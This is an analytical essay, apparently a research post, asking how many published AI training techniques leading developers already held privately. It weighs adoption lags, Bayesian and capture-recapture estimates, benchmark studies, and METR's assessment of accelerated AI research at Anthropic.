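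Outside teams usually have enough compute for only the smallest models on such a ladder. Microsoft's smallest uses 365 million parameters per token, and in most architecture tests the company trains its models on at least 100 tokens for each of those parameters. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, that takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly as many as all the experiments in the rotary embeddings paper. A model that uses 6.1 billion parameters per token, still far smaller than Microsoft's final one, takes about 280 times as many operations. A developer reading an outside paper often can't tell whether the technique would still help at that larger size, and doesn't have the compute to test every promising technique there. It may leave a good idea unused for years because the published evidence looks much like the evidence for ideas that failed.

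## What adoption shows about the ideas leading developers already held

Leading developers have documented using four of the six techniques. Google, OpenAI or Anthropic may still have known some of them before outsiders published them, and adoption is weaker evidence of whether they did than one might expect.

### The six cases compared

| Technique | Publisher | First leading developer to document it | Lag | Grade of evidence | Sign that a leading developer already had it |
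|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | Zhuiyi Technology, March 2021 | Google, April 2022 | 13 months | First | None, though Google had other ways to encode distance |
| FlashAttention | Stanford-led team, May 2022 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 39 months | Second | Google had published the memory saving without the speed |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | None | | | None, though Google had published other ways to shrink the cache |
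| LoRA | Microsoft, June 2021 | Google, December 2023 | 30 months | Third | None, though Google had adapters |
| Direct preference optimization | Stanford, May 2023 | Meta, July 2024 | 14 months | First | Google had published a close equivalent |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | None | | | OpenAI says it had some of the core ideas behind R1 |

Nothing in the last column is the technique itself. Google's method of training on preferred and rejected responses comes closest, and outsiders know about it only because Google published it.

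Each lag ends with the first document in which a leading developer reports using the technique, so it is an upper limit on how long adoption took. FlashAttention has the longest lag partly because OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. Phil Tillet, the OpenAI engineer who created Triton, had written a version of FlashAttention by July 2023, 14 months after the paper. The lags for Google and Meta, which were describing their own main models, were 13 and 14 months.

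A lag of a few weeks between a technique's publication and a developer's report of using it would suggest that the developer already had the idea, because a company needs months to test a new component, train a large model with it and write up the results. Thirteen months is long enough for Google to have started from Su's blog post. But a long lag is weak evidence that a developer borrowed an idea, since it may have already been using the idea and waited to disclose it.

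### How much a visible switch reveals

When a developer replaces a working method of its own with a published one, the obvious explanation is that its staff learned about the new method from the paper. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they already had it. With $H$ for "the developer already had the idea" and $S$ for "outsiders see it switch after publication", the rule is

$$P(H|S)=\frac{P(S|H)\,P(H)}{P(S|H)\,P(H)+P(S|\text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

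The following numbers are invented. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer had the idea. If it did, it would probably have been using the idea already, which would leave no switch to see. But it might have shelved the idea until outside tests made it look more promising, so the probability of a visible switch is 0.2. If the developer lacked the idea, the probability is 0.6. Then

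$$P(H|S)=\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.6\times0.5}=0.25$$

Seeing the switch lowers the probability that the developer already had the idea from 50 to 25 per cent. An observer who started at 80 per cent would end at 57 per cent and still think it more likely than not.

If outsiders could inspect every model, finding no switch would also be informative. With the same numbers, it would raise the probability that the company already had the ideas from 50 to 67 per cent. But if the company discloses only a tenth of its switches, whether or not it already had the ideas, silence tells outsiders much less. The probability of a disclosed switch is then 0.02 if the company had the ideas and 0.06 if it did not, so silence raises the estimate only from 50 to 51 per cent. That is roughly the situation with multi-head latent attention and GRPO, about which no leading developer has disclosed anything.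 A disclosed switch would still lower the estimate to 25 per cent, because that result depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, which stays the same.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The most useful clue is a developer's earlier use of a plainly worse design, such as the position encodings in Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-3. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer would use the worse design in an expensive model with a probability of 0.1 if it already had the better one and 0.5 if it didn't. Combined with the visible switch, this would reduce the probability that the developer already had the better design from 25 to about 6 per cent.

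That calculation treats the two facts as independent, but they aren't. A developer can switch only if it was using something else before, so knowing that it switched already gives us some of the information about its earlier design. The right answer is therefore between 6 and 25 per cent. Also, T5 came out in October 2019, and Google could have found something better in the 17 months before Su's post without using it in a published model.

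A developer's crediting an outside paper adds little evidence about whether it already had the idea, but the details of its implementation can reveal more. A developer that used exactly YaRN's limits of 1 and 32 turns, which came from trial and error, would almost certainly have taken them from the paper. OpenAI's softmax bias differs from both of the designs it cites, which makes independent invention more plausible. Even an exact copy shows only where the final version came from, since the company might have dropped its own version in favor of a public one with better code.

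Statements by staff are more believable when they give up credit, as when a researcher says that a paper's idea was new to the company. Mark Chen's remark that DeepSeek had independently found some of OpenAI's ideas instead claimed credit for OpenAI. Dario Amodei's qualified praise for the cache in DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to an admission. No one at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have said plainly that any of the six ideas was new to their company.

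Dated internal documents, such as code or experiment logs from before a paper was published, would usually settle whether a developer already had the idea. They could also show that the company tested the idea and rejected it, which outsiders could not guess from a public switch years later.

### Estimating the share from overlap

An investigator with access to such records could go beyond single cases by listing useful techniques that outsiders published in some period and checking how many the company had found before publication. If the company had found 8 of 20, its share would be 40 per cent. These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented. Because 20 is a small sample, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 64 per cent.

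The same overlap can give an estimate of how many useful ideas there are to find, including those nobody has found yet. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of a second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the sizes of the two catches and $m$ for the number of fish in both, the estimated total is

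$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

Suppose outsiders published 20 useful techniques and the company found 30, including 8 of the published ones. The estimated total is 20 × 30 / 8 = 75. Together they found 42, which leaves an estimated 33 undiscovered. The company found 40 per cent of the estimated total (30 of 75) and 40 per cent of the published techniques (8 of 20). These shares always match because the formula assumes that the company is equally likely to find an idea whether or not outsiders found it.

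That assumption fails if some ideas are easier to find than others. In the next example, the company and the outsiders each find half of the easy ideas and a tenth of the hard ones.

| | Easy ideas | Hard ideas | All ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to find | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Found by outsiders | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by the company | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Found by both | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The company had 6 of the 20 published techniques, or 30 per cent, but only 20 of all 120 ideas, or 17 per cent. The formula also gives a total of 67 ideas instead of 120. Both errors occur because easy ideas make up half of the published list but only a sixth of all ideas, and the company is much more likely to have found the easy ones.

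The bias reverses when the company and outside researchers look for different kinds of techniques. Many techniques help only at large scale, where outsiders can't test them. Davidson (2026) imagines, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a mixture of experts that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If the company in the table also had 30 techniques that no outsider could afford to discover, it would hold 50 of 150 ideas, or 33 per cent. The overlap would still be 6 of 20, because none of those 30 would appear on the published list. An overlap study therefore measures how many publishable ideas a company holds, and could miss much of what it knows about large training runs.

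The method establishes little when applied to the six real cases. On a strict definition, public documents show that Google had none of the six techniques before they were published. The count rises to one if Google's preference method is treated as equivalent to direct preference optimization, and to two if its memory-saving attention is also treated as equivalent to FlashAttention. Even the strict count is compatible with Google having privately held many such techniques. A company that held 39 per cent of them would have a 5 per cent chance of holding none in a random sample of six, and these six are not a random sample.

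### Why secret duplicates stay hidden

Outsiders can see a developer use a published technique, but they seldom learn when the developer already had it before publication. Suppose outsiders publish 100 useful techniques, and a developer already has half of them. It later mentions using six that it already had and six that it lacked, citing the public paper each time. An outsider would count twelve adoptions, even though the developer had six of those techniques before they were published.

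The choice of cases adds to the problem, because lists of famous adoptions favour ideas that leading developers lacked. People remember techniques that large companies took up. If outsiders publish something worse than what the leading developers already use, those developers have no reason to adopt it, and it never gets onto such a list.

Closed models make both effects stronger. Most of the firm evidence about OpenAI's architecture comes from gpt-oss, which the company may have deliberately built from publicly known techniques.

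Some duplicates become known, usually because people talk. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris (2026) reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, and that OpenAI kept its early work on reasoning models secret for about ten months. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the reasoning work, which suggests that even a leading developer's staff can misjudge what their competitors have.

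### How much "secret sauce" companies have

Despite these examples, Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does not think AI companies have "that much secret sauce". Shlegeris estimated that the inside information from a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is as useful as a crystal ball that sees about 2.5 months into the future. The median estimate from company employees Shlegeris asked was similar.

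One reason for the low figure is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. Shlegeris concedes that these developers probably trained their models partly on the output of stronger ones, so their own methods may be further behind than the models' abilities suggest.

The 2.5-month estimate is also better evidence of how valuable secrets are to a safety researcher than of how many secrets there are. Shlegeris was asking what would help to make AI go well, and considers algorithms and architecture the least important kind of inside information for that purpose. No public change in architecture since GPT-1 seems important to Shlegeris for understanding alignment. The estimate would therefore hardly change if a company had secretly held rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and multi-head latent attention for years.

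Shlegeris also observes that, as far as outsiders know, little information was common knowledge across the leading companies without being public, and most secrets belonged to one company. Suppose each of three companies independently holds 40 per cent of the useful ideas that outsiders publish. Then 78 per cent of these ideas would already be known to at least one company, but only 6 per cent to all three. At least one leading developer would therefore learn something new from nearly every outside paper, even though most of the ideas were already in use somewhere.

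Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for company secrets in benchmark scores. They collected results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log c+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score, $c$ is the computation used in training, $\delta_t$ is the progress that all developers share in period $t$, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains for the individual model. Ten times as much computation raises the left-hand side by 0.79, which lifts a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent.

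The team found that computation accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Training computation grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models in the first and last periods. Shared progress over the same time had the effect of only a 7.5-fold increase in computation. On the equation's logarithmic scale, these increases are 3.7 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

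Company advantages were much larger in smaller models. The team estimates that Microsoft used computation 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. The term $\nu_j$ includes good datasets, engineering skill, the use of stronger models as teachers and any private techniques. A high value evidently does not measure inventiveness, since DeepSeek invented two of the six techniques in the table.

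Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After the team allowed for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from specialised models, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with a secret method that a company applies to everything it builds.

Two features of the study limit what it implies about secrets at the frontier. First, the team calculated computation from a model's parameters and training tokens. This formula suits pretraining but omits most of the computation used in reinforcement learning. Second, the comparison ends with GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 scores 142.5, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*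 (2026).

The same figures show how much a single private idea can matter. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, so the idea doesn't explain the whole difference. But a study that counts mainly pretraining could easily miss the most important private idea of its period.

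### The case for algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives computation much less weight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and suggested using loss to set limits on development. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

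The limit applies to most of the models, but not necessarily to the largest. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's wording does not rule out that Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, used more.

Kaplan and Mertens's team can both be right, because they compared different things. Over a period in which training computation grew 5,000-fold, that growth was bound to account for most of the improvement. When a company improves its models without much larger training runs, the improvement has to come from something other than training computation. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

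"Algorithmic progress" also covers more than secret techniques. It can include published methods, which Anthropic is free to use, and better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares public model designs and datasets, using small models. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training these models 12 times as efficient, while better designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient, an average gain of about 24 per cent a year.

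If algorithms dominate progress at Anthropic, public model designs, which improve at 24 per cent a year, cannot be the main reason. Some of the remaining progress may come from data and reinforcement learning, and some from published techniques whose benefits appear only at scales larger than Patel and Han's 10¹⁹ operations. The rest would come from private knowledge. Kaplan's figures show that methods matter a great deal, but not who discovered them, because the figures do not separate these sources.

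### Faster progress inside Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has carried out the closest thing to an outside inspection of a leading developer's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

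METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

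The underlying discoveries would have to be speeding up even more than the models. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has called improvements in algorithms and architecture "compute multipliers". A model's effective computation is the multiplier times the actual computation, so their growth rates add up on a logarithmic scale. If each used to supply half of the growth, and total growth doubles while computation keeps growing at its old rate, the multipliers have to grow three times as fast. If the multipliers used to supply two thirds, they have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of this project, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause.

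In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration may have come from Anthropic getting the full benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The blogger notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. This explanation would weaken METR's conclusion about AI, but it would also be evidence that leading developers do not all hold the same ideas, or at least do not all know how to use them equally well. DeepSeek's R1 had made the general approach public in January 2025.

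METR's team had considered other causes and thought that some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably did not come from AI. Its view of the more recent acceleration relies on evidence readers can't see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, and described it as information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows useful things its competitors do not, but readers cannot tell from them how many of those things are techniques. A forecast, or a description of what is slowing the company down, could help a competitor choose its projects even if it described no new technique.

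The reaction to the assessment also tests Shlegeris's view that well-connected outsiders miss little. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. Greenblatt's forecast was wrong partly because the public evidence had changed and partly because the best evidence was secret.

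### Whether the older cases are still a good guide

Researchers outside the leading developers published all six techniques between March 2021 and May 2024. At that time, humans still did most AI research, and Google still described many of its methods in papers. Both facts affect what the cases can show about developers now.

An invented example illustrates the effect of AI research. Fifty outside groups each have a 2 per cent chance of finding a technique in a year, and a company has a 10 per cent chance. If they all search at a steady rate, the company finds the technique before any outsider about 9 per cent of the time. If AI triples the company's rate but not the outsiders', that rises to 24 per cent. Outsiders would still find most techniques first, but the share that the company already had when they became public would more than double.

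Outsiders have AI too, so their rate of discovery should also rise. If it also tripled, the company's share would go back to 9 per cent. That is unlikely, because the companies keep their best models to themselves for a while and can run them on far more processors. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 scored 181.8 on the company's index. More than two months later, in early December, Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored lower, at 179.4.

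Shlegeris had predicted something like this. Competition was forcing companies to release models quickly, which kept the insiders' advantage small. But a company whose AI was speeding up its own research might get far enough ahead to stop hurrying, and its products would then reveal less and less about its internal work. Having 2.5 months of foresight would also be much more valuable, because more would happen in that time.

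AI has not yet replaced the researchers who came up with most of the ideas in this history. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. As long as people choose the research directions, a company can still miss an idea because nobody there was looking for it.

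Secrecy hides evidence of who discovered what, even if it doesn't affect who makes the discoveries. Outsiders know about Google's equivalent of direct preference optimization and its memory-saving attention method because Google published both. If a leading developer found something similar today and kept it private, the last column of the table would read "None". A list of techniques from 2026 might therefore suggest that leading developers had fewer of the ideas in advance, even if they had more.

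Anthropic has acknowledged that the public "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Its proposal in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is to report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these figures would measure how often Anthropic already had an idea when someone else published it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. Those evaluators could count such cases from dated internal records and publish a result such as "8 of 20" without naming any techniques.
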